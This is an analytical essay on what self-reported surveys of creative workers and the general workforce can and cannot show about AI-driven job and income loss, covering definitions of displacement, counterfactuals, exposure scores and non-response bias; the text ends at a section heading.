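# What self-reported harm surveys can and cannot tell us about AI labour displacement

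## What a harm survey measures and what displacement means

A harm survey asks people whether they have lost work, income or a job because of artificial intelligence (AI). Trade associations and researchers began asking workers this after 2022, when the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and then the chatbot ChatGPT, brought generative AI (software that produces text or pictures on request) to the general public. Journalists and campaigners now quote the answers in a debate about the future of employment, in which experts disagree widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity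 growth over a decade. Reports from people who say they have already lost work can seem more reliable than such forecasts.

### Four claims in one answer

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British organisation for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors about generative AI. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 787 people responded and that 36% of the translators among them said they had already lost work because of generative AI. A translator who says this is claiming both that they lost work and that AI caused the loss. People who quote such answers in an argument about jobs usually add two more claims.

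The translator claims that she lost work. She is well placed to know this, although "lost work" is a loose phrase that covers both one cancelled commission and the end of a career. She also claims that AI caused the loss. This kind of claim, whether from a worker or an employer, is an attribution. It is harder to be sure of, because a client who stops sending work may have bought software, found someone cheaper or run out of money.

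A yes-or-no question about lost income doesn't measure how much was lost. The Freelance League of Japan did ask about the amount, and The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* lists respondents who lost 10 to 50 percent of their income separately from those who lost more than half. A translator also can't know from her own case what happens to other workers or in later years. She can say what she expects, but that is different from reporting a loss. In the British survey, 77% of the translators thought AI would harm their future income, more than twice the share who had lost work. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* likewise covers both income already lost and a fear of being replaced.

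Coverage of the Society of Authors' result shows how easily these are confused. 80 Level's *A third of translators, a quarter of illustrators have lost their jobs* reported lost work as lost jobs, although freelancers may have dozens of clients and no salaried job. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* described the same percentages as "cancelled or redirected commissions". Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work to AI* was the most careful, because "think" makes clear that the survey collected respondents' beliefs about causes.

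In the same survey, 43% of translators said the value of their income had fallen because of AI. People often merge this result with the first. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of translators reported less valuable income but no lost work.

### What counts as displacement

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines a displaced worker as someone aged 20 or over who reports losing or leaving a job because the employer closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the position or shift was eliminated. By that definition, 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 to 2025. This figure also comes from a survey, and technology is not among the three reasons. The definition includes a clerk whose firm went bankrupt but excludes a freelance illustrator who has lost half her clients to an image generator, because she has not lost a job.

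Economists tend to apply the word "displacement" to tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe a "displacement effect", in which capital (machines or software) takes over tasks that people used to do. They also describe a "reinstatement effect", in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines, raising the demand for labour again. For example, software might write all of a translator's first drafts, and the translator might still work a full week checking them.

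A forecast about jobs needs a third sense of displacement: a fall in the amount of human work demanded in a job or occupation because AI does it instead. Several things that workers reasonably describe as harm are not displacement by this definition. Suppose a translation agency buys 3,000 hours of human work a year. Anna and Ben are freelancers who work 1,000 hours each at £30 an hour, and Clara, a staff member, works the other 1,000. The table lists five changes AI might cause, each considered separately.

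| Event | What happens | Who has a loss to report | Human hours the agency buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost commission | Software translates a 50-hour manual that Anna was expecting. The agency gives her 50 hours of checking machine drafts instead, at the same rate. | Anna | 3,000 |
| Lower rate | The agency points to the price of chatbots and cuts Anna's rate to £24. She works the same hours and earns £6,000 less. | Anna | 3,000 |
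| Lost job | The agency dismisses Clara, finds that software cannot do her work, and buys the same 1,000 hours from her as a freelancer. | Clara | 3,000 |
| Work moves to another person | A chatbot corrects Ben's weak English, so he can take over 500 of Anna's hours. | Anna | 3,000 |
| Job never offered | Clara retires. Software does her work and the agency does not recruit. | Nobody | 2,000 |

Anna and Clara would be right to say that they had lost work, pay or a job because of AI, yet the agency still buys 3,000 hours of human work. When Clara retires, however, human work falls by a third and a harm survey records no harm, because the graduate who would have got her job can't know there would have been a vacancy.

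An agency that needs fewer hours can probably also pay less for them, so a lower rate may well be a symptom of displacement elsewhere in the market. But a lower rate does not by itself establish displacement. This is also why *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll data, treats reduced hiring and departures from existing jobs separately.

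### Compared with what?

The fall should be measured against the hours the agency would have bought without AI, because a comparison with last year is often misleading. Suppose the agency wins a large new customer and would have needed 3,600 hours this year, but software does 600 of them. Anna, Ben and Clara are as busy as they were last year, but AI has still displaced 600 hours of human work. Now suppose the agency instead loses a customer to a recession and cuts its purchases to 2,500 hours, as it would have done without AI. AI has displaced no work in this case, even though the agency buys 500 fewer hours than last year.

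The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person or market without AI. Nobody can observe it, so respondents and researchers both have to estimate it. A respondent who blames AI has compared the year she had with the year she thinks she would have had without it. Researchers usually base their estimates on other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask where the employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations would be "if it had kept pace" with that of workers of similar age in less-exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard assume that without chatbots, users' pay and hours would have changed in much the same way as non-users'. Both comparisons use difference-in-differences methods, which subtract the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group.

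The substitute can be wrong, for example when displaced workers move into the occupation used for comparison, as Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*. Suppose two occupations have 1,000 workers each, and AI displaces 100 people from one, all of whom find work in the other. A researcher who uses the growing occupation to estimate what would have happened without AI will expect 1,100 workers in the shrinking one, find 900, and report a shortfall of 200, double the true figure.

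### How many lost, and how much

Most harm surveys measure prevalence, which is the share of a group that reports a loss of any size. But most arguments about the economy depend on the average effect, the mean change in work or earnings that AI causes across the whole group, including people who gained or saw no change.

The average effect of AI on income can't be calculated from the prevalence of harm alone. For example, if 36 of 100 translators with equal incomes lose income to AI, the prevalence is 36%. If each of the 36 loses 5% and nothing changes for the rest, average income falls by 1.8%. If each loses half instead, it falls by 18%. If each loses 10% while the other 64 use AI to earn 10% more, average income rises by 2.8%.

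A British survey of photographers shows how reported harm differs from displacement, and why the size of either is hard to measure. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), respondents to the Association of Photographers' survey also reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year. Both findings could be true, since many members might lose some commissions while earnings rose overall, and earnings might have risen further without AI. However, the Association's *Brave New World?* (2026) puts income "down by 142%", and money coming in cannot fall by more than 100%.

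PetaPixel reports a combined loss of £1,012 million, or £34,900 per person. That would require about 29,000 photographers, but the association has an estimated 3,000 members. The dollar figure printed beside the total, $1.4 million, suggests that the total is a thousand times too large. If so, the average loss is based on about 29 people. The share of members who lost work might still be right, but the reported size of the loss is not reliable evidence.

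### Exposure scores

Many studies sort occupations by exposure score instead of asking people about harm. The score rates how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) reduces it to which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them.

The most widely used exposure scores date from 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from the AI company OpenAI, produced them. The team started from the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. Human and AI judges decided, for each task, whether access to a language-model tool would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality, and the team added up the judgments for each occupation. The best-known result is that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and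 19% have at least half.

These scores are not percentages of jobs at risk. If a task takes half the time, an employer might need half as many people, or might keep them all and sell twice as much, and the score would be the same. The scores also don't measure how much people use AI. Meng and Chen stress that exposure measures task coverage, not hours, and cite surveys in which employed American adults used generative AI for only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time between late 2024 and mid-2026.

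The scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe work by Yin and colleagues, who applied the 2023 rules with three AI models from 2026 and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. Lund and colleagues call such scores "signals, not forecasts". That seems right, and the caution applies beyond forecasting, because researchers use the scores to sort workers into affected and comparison groups.

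### Three other kinds of evidence

Platform records come from websites where freelancers find clients. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes the data from Upwork, one of the largest. Clients post short, usually remote jobs, freelancers bid for them, and the site records contracts, earnings and work history. Since many freelancers finish several projects a month, changes show up quickly. Researchers treat the release of a tool such as ChatGPT as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside their control that affects some workers, such as proofreaders, more than others, so that the groups can be compared. The records cover only what happens on the site, so a freelancer who takes her clients elsewhere looks the same as one who has lost her clients.

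Administrative data are records kept for payroll, tax or public administration, and they do not depend on anyone's opinion about causes. In Britain, employers report to the tax authority every time they pay their staff. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) says the resulting figures cover every employee on a payroll rather than a sample, so non-response is not a problem. The figures leave out self-employed income. In the United States, researchers often use data from the private payroll company ADP, which handles payroll for one in six workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

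The third kind links survey answers to records for the same people. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers through Statistics Denmark, which can reach every Dane by digital mailbox. They invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations to each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The occupations include journalists, software developers and office clerks, but not translators or illustrators. A register of employees supplies each person's monthly earnings, hours, occupation and industry. The survey asked about chatbot use, employers' policies and changes in tasks, so the study links AI use to pay but does not check whether people who report a loss really had one.

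### Why ask workers at all

Harm surveys are still used partly because they are cheaper. A trade association can send a questionnaire to its own members within a month, while the Danish study needed a national statistics office. Speed is a much stronger reason to survey the self-employed, who in Britain report their income to the tax authority through a yearly return. It is a weaker reason to survey employees, because the ONS publishes its first payroll estimate two to three weeks after the period it covers.

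The best reason to use a harm survey is that it can reach workers whom the official American payroll survey misses. BLS's *An improved estimate of self-employment hours* explains that the payroll survey does not cover independent contractors or people who work for themselves in unincorporated businesses. Many illustrators and translators work this way. BLS notes that its household survey does include the unincorporated self-employed, but an association of translators knows where to find translators and can ask them about AI directly.

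The Society of Authors also had its own reasons for asking. It told respondents that their answers would be "invaluable as we continue to lobby Government and industry", in a release reprinted in full in downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators ...* (2024). That purpose is relevant to who chose to reply, but it is no reason to dismiss the answers. Some of what the members described would be hard to find elsewhere. About 8% of the translators had used generative AI because a publisher or other client asked them to, and the Japanese freelancers described clients who wanted shorter deadlines and lower fees, and who often made using AI tools a condition of the work. A payroll record would show the fee, if it covered freelancers at all, but not what the client had asked for.

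## What workers have reported about AI and lost income

Most of the figures on AI and lost income come from writers, translators, illustrators and photographers, most of whom are freelancers. Researchers have surveyed the general workforce less often, and a far smaller share of workers in those surveys report a loss.

### The first surveys of translators and illustrators

In October 2023 CEATL, a European federation of literary translators' associations, surveyed about 1,500 translators in 34 of its member associations. About 10% had at some point been asked to correct a computer-generated translation, a job called post-editing. A third of those said that clients had never, or only occasionally, told them a machine had produced the text. Translators can usually confirm from their own correspondence that a client asked them to post-edit.

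Three months later the Society of Authors asked whether people had already lost work because of generative AI, and 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had. The value of their income had fallen because of AI, according to 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators. In every group, more people expected AI to reduce their income than said it already had. The European Writers' Council reported that 78% of illustrators, 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers thought AI would reduce their future income.

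The 787 respondents also included novelists, poets, journalists and scriptwriters, so the figures for translators and illustrators are based on much smaller groups. If a fifth of the respondents were translators, for example, the 36% would represent about 57 people. The survey also took place only 14 months after ChatGPT's release.

### Asking about pay instead of lost work

Several British unions, including the Society of Authors, helped recruit respondents for another survey later in 2024. It was part of CREAATIF, a project run by Queen Mary University of London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's two rounds. Between June and August, 151 people answered 39 questions, and in October another 132 answered a shorter questionnaire. Three-quarters of the 283 respondents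 belonged to a union and 77% were self-employed or freelance.

The researchers asked people how generative AI had affected aspects of their work, and respondents could report improvement or decline. On pay, 39% said it had "diminished" and 16% said it had "greatly diminished", a total of 55%. Freelancers were twice as likely as employees to report lower pay (61% against 30%). On job security, 68% reported a decline. Translators were the most likely to do so, at 86%, although the sample contained only 38 of them.

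Nearly a third of respondents said AI had improved their productivity, and 16% of employees said it had improved their job security, compared with 5% of freelancers. A yes-or-no question about lost work would not have recorded these benefits.

Other answers in the same project suggest less harm than the 55% does. The first questionnaire also asked about commissioning and contracts, and the most common answer there was that AI had left them largely unaffected. Only 15% said they were keeping less revenue because of AI. A campaigner could quote the 55% and a sceptic the 15% from the same study, and both figures could be accurate, since someone may feel that fees in general have fallen without being able to point to a contract that changed.

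The project also recorded what was happening to voice actors, for whom good figures are scarce. Among respondents in the performing arts, a category that includes acting, 82% said their job security had diminished. One voice artist complained that clients expected performances to be cheap because AI voice software was cheap. Another asked a client to sign a clause about AI. The client promised not to clone or sell the actor's voice, but declined to put this in writing and eventually stopped replying. This actor lost a job because of AI, but through a contract dispute, and the client may have hired another actor who didn't ask for the clause.

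### Letting people answer "possibly"

An Australian survey shows how much results depend on the answer options. For *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) at Macquarie University surveyed members of the Australian Society of Authors in November and December 2024, with the society's support. They offered three $200 prizes to encourage replies and received 419 responses, 85% of them from people who were writers only.

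One question was "Have you lost job opportunities due to generative AI?" Of the respondents, 7% were certain that they had, 18% thought it possible, 31% thought it unlikely, 21% said definitely not, and 23% were unsure.

If the researchers had accepted only yes or no, the people who answered "possible" would have had to choose, and the result could have been anything from 7% to 25%, even if everyone who was unsure had said no. Nobody knows how many of the British translators who reported lost work would have chosen "possible" if they could. The Australian 7% is not a correction of the British 36%, because the Australians were mostly book authors and the 36% applies only to translators. The British survey also found much more concern about future income among translators than among writers.

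Liang and colleagues also asked whether anyone had wanted to pay respondents less on the assumption that they would use AI. Only 1% were certain this had happened, 6% thought it possible and 60% were certain it had not. Respondents were much surer about this than about lost opportunities, probably because they take part in fee negotiations but seldom hear about commissions they were never offered.

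A Belgian survey asked translators whether their turnover had fallen and, if so, why. According to The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, just over a third earned less in 2024 than in 2023, just under a third earned more, and 31.6% earned the same. Of those whose turnover had fallen, one in three attributed the fall to AI. Another 20% said AI had nothing to do with it, citing the loss of a major client or economic and political uncertainty.

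About 12% of all the Belgian translators (a third of just over a third) blamed AI for a fall in turnover. That is far below the 43% of British translators who said AI had reduced the value of their income, even though the Belgian figures cover a later period. The countries and samples differ, so the order of the questions can't explain the whole gap. But asking about turnover first probably helps, because respondents have to compare two years' accounts before they are asked about a cause, and those who earned more are never asked about one.

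### Novelists and ghostwriters in 2025

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in the United Kingdom between February and May 2025. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers and the rest published their own books.

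The 39% of novelists who reported lost income described losses other than publishers replacing them with software. Some believed that AI-generated books were taking their readers. Others had found imitations on sale under their own names. Many had lost side work. According to the University of Cambridge, most authors cannot live on novels alone and also take on jobs such as copywriting and translation. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, so losing one regular copywriting client could matter more than a bad year for the novels. Because the reported losses include side work, the survey of novelists partly measures what was happening to copywriters and translators.

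Some American writers have higher incomes to lose. In the summer of 2025, Gotham Ghostwriters, a company that finds ghostwriters for clients, surveyed writing professionals with the author Josh Bernoff. Excluding fiction authors, their average age was 51 and their median income was $91,200, according to Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession* (2025). Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) reports that 806 freelancers and people at small agencies took part, and that nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work. About three in four freelancers and corporate writers expected opportunities to decline.

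In the same survey, 21% of advanced AI users reported increased demand. Subtracting this from the "nearly half" would not give a net loss, because the 21% is a share of advanced users and the "nearly half" is a share of freelancers. The result does show that a survey can detect gains if it includes questions about them.

### Photographers and illustrators

When Britain's Association of Photographers surveyed its members in September 2024, 30% said they had lost work to generative AI. According to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, the share had risen to 58% by February 2025. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* instead describes an increase of "21 per cent" over those five months. That would make the February share 51% if it means percentage points, or about 36% if it means a proportional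 rise.

It is also unclear whether the share changed in the following year. PetaPixel gives the same figure, 58%, for the January 2026 survey, which about 600 of some 3,000 members answered. The share may have stayed the same, or coverage of the newer survey may have used the older figure.

The average reported loss rose by 142%, from £14,400 in early 2025 to £34,900 in January 2026. The association's impossible claim that income was "down by 142%" surely comes from this increase.

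1854 Photography also gives a loss of £43.2 million for the whole membership of the Association of Photographers, which is exactly the earlier average of £14,400 multiplied by 3,000. This calculation assumes that members who did not answer the survey lost as much on average as those who did. But the association's 3,000 members include students, who have few commissions to lose, as well as photographers' agents and affiliated businesses.

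1854 Photography reports that 32% of illustrators had lost work to AI, somewhat above the Society of Authors' figure of 26%. A later questionnaire, for the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* (2026), invites people to take part whether AI has affected them "directly, indirectly, or not at all", which should bring in some illustrators who have lost no work. Respondents are also told that their answers will inform campaigns and conversations with the government.

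### How the 2024 figures returned in 2026

In January 2026 the associations of photographers and illustrators joined the Society of Authors, the actors' union Equity and the Independent Society of Musicians to publish *Brave New World?*, a report calling for regulation of generative AI. Its figures for translators and illustrators look like new evidence. According to Publishers Weekly, 43% of literary translators and 37% of the Society of Authors' illustrators had seen their earnings fall, and 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators had lost commissions.

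All four percentages match those from January 2024. A new survey would be very unlikely to reproduce all four, and the Association of Photographers describes the joint report as drawing on "recent surveys and published information". The translators' 36% is therefore a single measurement, made two years before the report came out. The Society of Authors had credited its 2024 survey when it used the figures in a June 2025 campaign statement, which Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* quotes.

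The 36% figure doesn't cover anything after January 2024, so its repetition in 2024, 2025 and 2026 is not evidence that the share has held steady. AI translation has improved since then, and a new survey might well find a higher share.

The joint report also contains much higher figures for authors. According to Publishers Weekly, 86% said AI had already reduced their earnings, 72% that it had cut job opportunities and 57% that their career was no longer sustainable. Two of these percentages also appear in the 2024 survey, but as measures of worry about the future, with 86% of respondents concerned that AI devalues human-made work and 57% of non-fiction writers expecting it to harm their income. The match may be a coincidence, but comparing the new figures with the 36% still requires knowing when the authors answered and how many there were.

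Press coverage again mixed losses with fears. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* leads with the musicians' fears and reports the illustrators' lost commissions further down. The Association of Photographers wrote that the report "represents over 80,000 individual creators", which is roughly the combined membership of the five organisations. Digital Camera World says the surveys covered 10,000 people.

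### Surveys of the general workforce

In the first quarter of 2026, the polling company Gallup asked Americans who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. James and Pendell (2026) report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that 1% named AI or automation. Four in five respondents had lost their jobs within the past year.

Many of the others mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. James and Pendell point out that AI may have influenced some of those decisions without anyone telling the workers. If an employer buys software and closes a department, both the employer and the workers will probably call it restructuring.

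The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the market research company YouGov to ask 1,250 employed American adults directly about AI between 30 July and 4 August 2026. He published the results in the Fortune article *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). His first question began "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI" and gave the automation of a previous job's tasks as an example. About 3%, or some 38 people, said yes, and about as many were not sure. About 95% said no.

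Dixon also asked about gains. About 6% of respondents had found a job that did not exist before AI (his examples were data labeller and compliance specialist), and about 9% had received a promotion they believed was related to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few people reported losing a job. But his sample makes the balance look better than it is, because it included only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking.

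### Open and prompted questions

Gallup asked an open question, so people had to think of the reason themselves. Dixon used a prompted question, asking people whether AI was to blame. Most harm surveys use prompted questions.

A poll by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing software, shows how prompting can affect survey answers. On 29 July 2026, the company and the survey firm Pollfish questioned 1,000 Americans who had lost a job within the previous two years through downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts. Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026) leads with the finding that 53% believed AI or automation had played a role. That figure consists of 22% who said their employer had told them that automation had replaced them and 31% who suspected AI without confirmation. The remaining 47% did not believe AI had played a role, and the poll had no separate category for people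 who did not know.

Gallup and Resume Genius surveyed Americans who had lost their jobs, only months apart. In Gallup's survey, 1% gave AI as the reason, while 53% of Resume Genius's respondents suspected AI was involved. The Resume Genius respondents also reported their employers' explanations. The most common were cost-cutting and restructuring, much the same reasons that Gallup's respondents gave for their layoffs. Someone whose employer blamed restructuring could answer "restructuring" to Gallup and "I suspect AI was involved" to Resume Genius without contradicting herself.

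The surveys differed in more than prompting. Gallup asked for the primary reason, while Resume Genius counted any role for AI. Resume Genius's respondents could also have found new jobs since, while Gallup's were all still out of work. But even the share of Resume Genius's respondents who reported an explicit statement from their employer, 22%, is far higher than Gallup's 1%, and people should remember being told that a machine had replaced them even without a prompt. Either the two companies reached very different groups of people or many of the answers are unreliable.

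Open questions tend to understate AI's role, because people usually offer one reason and often repeat the one their employer gave them. Prompted questions tend to overstate it, because they also count people for whom AI was a minor cause or who had not considered it until they were asked. A pollster could measure the difference by asking the same people both questions, with the open one first.

### Why 36%, 3% and 1% do not contradict one another

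The three best-known results come from different people answering different questions.

| | Translators | Employed workers | Laid-off workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share blaming AI | 36% | About 3% | 1% |
| Who answered | Translators among 787 British authors | 1,250 American adults with jobs | Americans out of work after a layoff |
| What they had lost | Any amount of work | A job | The job whose loss left them unemployed |
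| Period | Up to January 2024 | 2023 to summer 2026 | Mostly the year before the survey in early 2026 |
| Type of question | Prompted | Prompted, with an example | Open, main reason only |

Anna, the freelance translator in the earlier example who lost 50 hours of work on a manual to software, belongs in the 36%. She would answer no to Dixon's question because she still works as a translator, and Gallup would not count her among laid-off workers. Clara, whom the agency dismissed and then used as a freelancer, could answer yes to Dixon's question. Gallup could have included her only while she was out of work, and would have counted her in the 1% only if she had said "software" rather than "they cut my position".

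Job losses in a small occupation also barely change a national figure. If one worker in a thousand is a translator and all of the country's translators lost their jobs to AI, Dixon's figure would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. A low national figure is therefore compatible with a high figure for translators.

The gap between Dixon's 3% and Gallup's 1% is harder to explain. Job losses caused by AI should be more common among laid-off people than among workers in general, so Gallup's figure should be higher. Three percent of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs is nearly 5 million people. James and Pendell cite an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges for March 2026. At that rate, there would have been about 80 million between January 2023 and July 2026, and Dixon's result would imply that AI caused about 6% of them.

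The wording could explain a difference of that size. Suppose AI contributed to 6 of every 100 layoffs, and five of the six workers affected answered "restructuring" or "cost-cutting" when Gallup asked for the main reason. Both surveys would then be accurate. Dixon's figure may also be too high, because some of his respondents may have counted the end of a contract or a second job as losing a job, and others may have answered yes by mistake.

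## Who answers, who is missing and how many answers are mistaken

In a Society of Authors survey, 36% of translators said AI had cost them work. That share may hold for British translators in general, or only for those who chose to reply. Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, is the main statistical weakness of trade associations' surveys. Dixon's finding that about 3% of employed Americans had lost a job to AI has another weakness. Only about 38 people said yes, and a few dozen careless answers could account for all of them.

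### How much the silent members could change

Suppose that a share r of a group answers a survey and that a share p of those who answer report a loss. The people who reported a loss then make up rp of the whole group. Among the silent share, 1 − r, it is possible that nobody had a loss or that everybody did. The true share must therefore lie between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

Economists call these worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the people who did not respond. The Society of Authors received 787 responses and has about 12,500 members, so r is about 0.063. With p at 0.36, the lower bound is 0.063 × 0.36, or about 2%. Adding the 0.937 who did not respond gives an upper bound of about 96%.

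This is only an illustration, because the survey was also open to non-members and the response rate among translators is unknown. But any survey with so few replies would have bounds almost as wide, since the distance between them is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, whatever people answer. For example, if 58% of the 600 photographers who replied to their association had lost work, the bounds for its 3,000 members would be 12% and 92%.

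The extremes are hard to believe, because the true share could be 2% only if none of the translators who didn't reply had lost work, and 96% only if all of them had. It is more useful to suppose that translators who had lost work were k times as likely to reply as the others. If the reported share is p, the true share is then p / (p + k(1 − p)). With k at 2, a reported 36% means a true 22%. With k at one half, perhaps because some translators who had lost work had left the profession, the true share is 53%. For the true share to be 2%, k would have to be nearly 28. The survey is therefore good evidence that more than a few translators believed they had lost work to AI, but weak evidence that the share was a third rather than a fifth or a half.

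### Weighting the answers and paying people to take part

Pollsters usually deal with non-response by weighting. If young translators reply less often than other people, pollsters give each young translator's answer more weight. This works only if the young translators who replied resemble those who did not.

In April 2020, a month after Norway's COVID-19 lockdown began, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to take part in a survey about work, most of them online. The agency also had employment and earnings records for everyone in the sample, including those who didn't respond. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey answers with these records. About 47% of the online group completed the survey. Based on their answers alone, the share of the group employed before the lockdown could have been anywhere from 30%, if none of the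 non-respondents had jobs, to 83%, if all of them did. According to the records, it was 57%.

The researchers also built a test for non-response bias into the invitations. They randomly assigned people different chances, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth $110. Because the groups were random, their respondents should have given similar answers on average if the decision to reply had nothing to do with people's work. But 7.5% of respondents with no chance of a prize had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% of those with the best chances.

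The researchers could estimate from such differences what the prize had changed. Among people who would have answered without a prize, 3.4% had lost their job or been temporarily laid off. Among those who answered only because of the better prize, the share was about 32%, although this estimate is rough. The Norwegians hit hardest by the lockdown were therefore more likely to need an incentive to reply, whereas critics of harm surveys often suspect that people with losses are the keenest to reply. This shows that the direction of the bias is hard to guess. It doesn't show that the Society of Authors' 36% is too low, because a statistics agency's lockdown survey is very different from a trade body's survey about AI.

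A higher response rate did not make the survey more accurate either. According to the records, 9.1% of the population had lost employment. The share was 7.9% among respondents who had no chance of a prize and about 11.2% among those with the best chances, even though more of the latter group replied (52% against 46%). Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status raised the error in the second figure from 2.1 percentage points to 4.6. Dutz and colleagues conclude that who takes part matters more than the number of participants.

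Randomly assigned prizes are better at detecting bias than at removing it. They narrowed the worst-case bounds on employment only from 30–83% to 34–83%. One difficulty was that non-respondents included at least two kinds of people, those who saw the invitation and declined and those who never saw it. People who replied only after a reminder earned less than the early respondents, while those who replied only for the prize had earned more before the lockdown. The researchers got narrower and more accurate bounds when they modelled the two kinds of non-respondent separately.

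A trade association cannot see its members' pay records, but it could still run the prize test. The Australian researchers who surveyed authors in 2024 offered everyone a chance to win one of three $200 prizes. If they had offered that chance to only a randomly chosen half of the members, they could have compared the two halves' answers and learned whether non-response was distorting the result.

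### The people a survey does not reach

Some people are missing because the survey is not sent to them. Translators who lose most of their work may leave the trade and stop paying for membership of their association, so its next survey will not include them. Suppose that 36 of an association's 100 translators have lost work and that 20 of the 36 then leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find 16 with losses, so reported harm would fall from 36% to 20% without anyone's situation improving.

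Many translators are considering leaving the profession. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) describes a survey of 381 members of this British association in the summer of 2024. Two-thirds intended to stay in the profession for at least five years, while 30 wrote that they were considering leaving, most often because of too little work or low rates. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a Quebec survey at the end of 2025, in which 29% of the 197 translators who answered the question were thinking of leaving because of AI tools and another 18% were undecided. Both surveys could still reach these translators, but a later survey of the same associations could miss many of them if they leave.

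Dixon's sample has a similar gap because it contained no jobless people. Unemployment was only 4.1% at the time, so the worst-case bounds are narrow enough to be useful. If none of the unemployed had lost a job to AI, Dixon's 3% would become 2.9% of the whole workforce, and if all of them had, it would become 7%. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. James and Pendell report that only 6% of the unemployed adults in Gallup's survey were out of work because of a layoff, and only 1% of those named AI as the main reason. The bounds leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

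People who were never hired are even harder to count. A graduate who never finds a first translation job has no reason to join a translators' association. Of the 186 respondents in Quebec who gave their experience, only 4 had been in the profession for two years or less, while 91 had been in it for more than twenty. AI can't be the whole explanation, since the profession was already ageing and Canadian translation programmes have been attracting fewer students. But of the 48 translators in the survey who were in a position to supervise a student's work placement, nearly half said AI tools had made them less willing or unwilling to do so. If they supervise fewer placements as a result, some students will lose a way into the profession, and later surveys of members won't record this loss.

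All these gaps tend to make reported harm too low, but missing replies from members with no complaint tend to make it too high. The Bookseller announced one survey under the headline *SoA launches new survey on impact of generative AI*, and authors whom AI had not affected could reasonably have decided that it wasn't meant for them. Bowker and Rodrigues suspect that freelancers may be "particularly motivated to respond to surveys" because they are more exposed to AI than staff translators. Their own questionnaire took about 45 minutes, and a translator with little work has more time for that than one with a deadline. Of roughly 2,750 members invited, 499 started it, 307 answered the question about lost work and 175 finished.

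The people who replied included some who viewed AI favourably or used it, as well as those angry about it. In Quebec, 44% of respondents had mixed feelings about AI's growing role in translation, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Among the translators in the British survey, 37% had used generative AI in their own work. These answers make an extreme bias towards people who lost work less likely, but they don't rule out some bias, because people can like a tool and still lose work to it.

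### When members are the right people to ask

A trade body can fairly respond to critics that professional translators are the right people to ask whether AI has taken work from professional translators, and that a sample of the whole workforce would be worse. If one worker in a thousand is a translator, Dixon's 1,250 respondents would include one or two. Bowker and Rodrigues make a careful version of this argument. They consider members of the Quebec association well placed to show how AI is affecting Canadian translation, because most translation in Canada is into French, most Canadian French speakers live in Quebec, and the association is the country's largest.

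The Society of Authors' figure shouldn't be dismissed just because its members are unlike the general public. Applying it to office workers would be a mistake, but the Society did not do that. Even when a survey is sent to the right people, though, many of them may not reply. The Quebec researchers invited every member of the group they surveyed and published the number invited, so readers can see that about 11% answered the question on lost work. The Society of Authors could make its figure much more informative by publishing how many of its members are translators and how many of those replied.

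### Mistaken answers to a rare question

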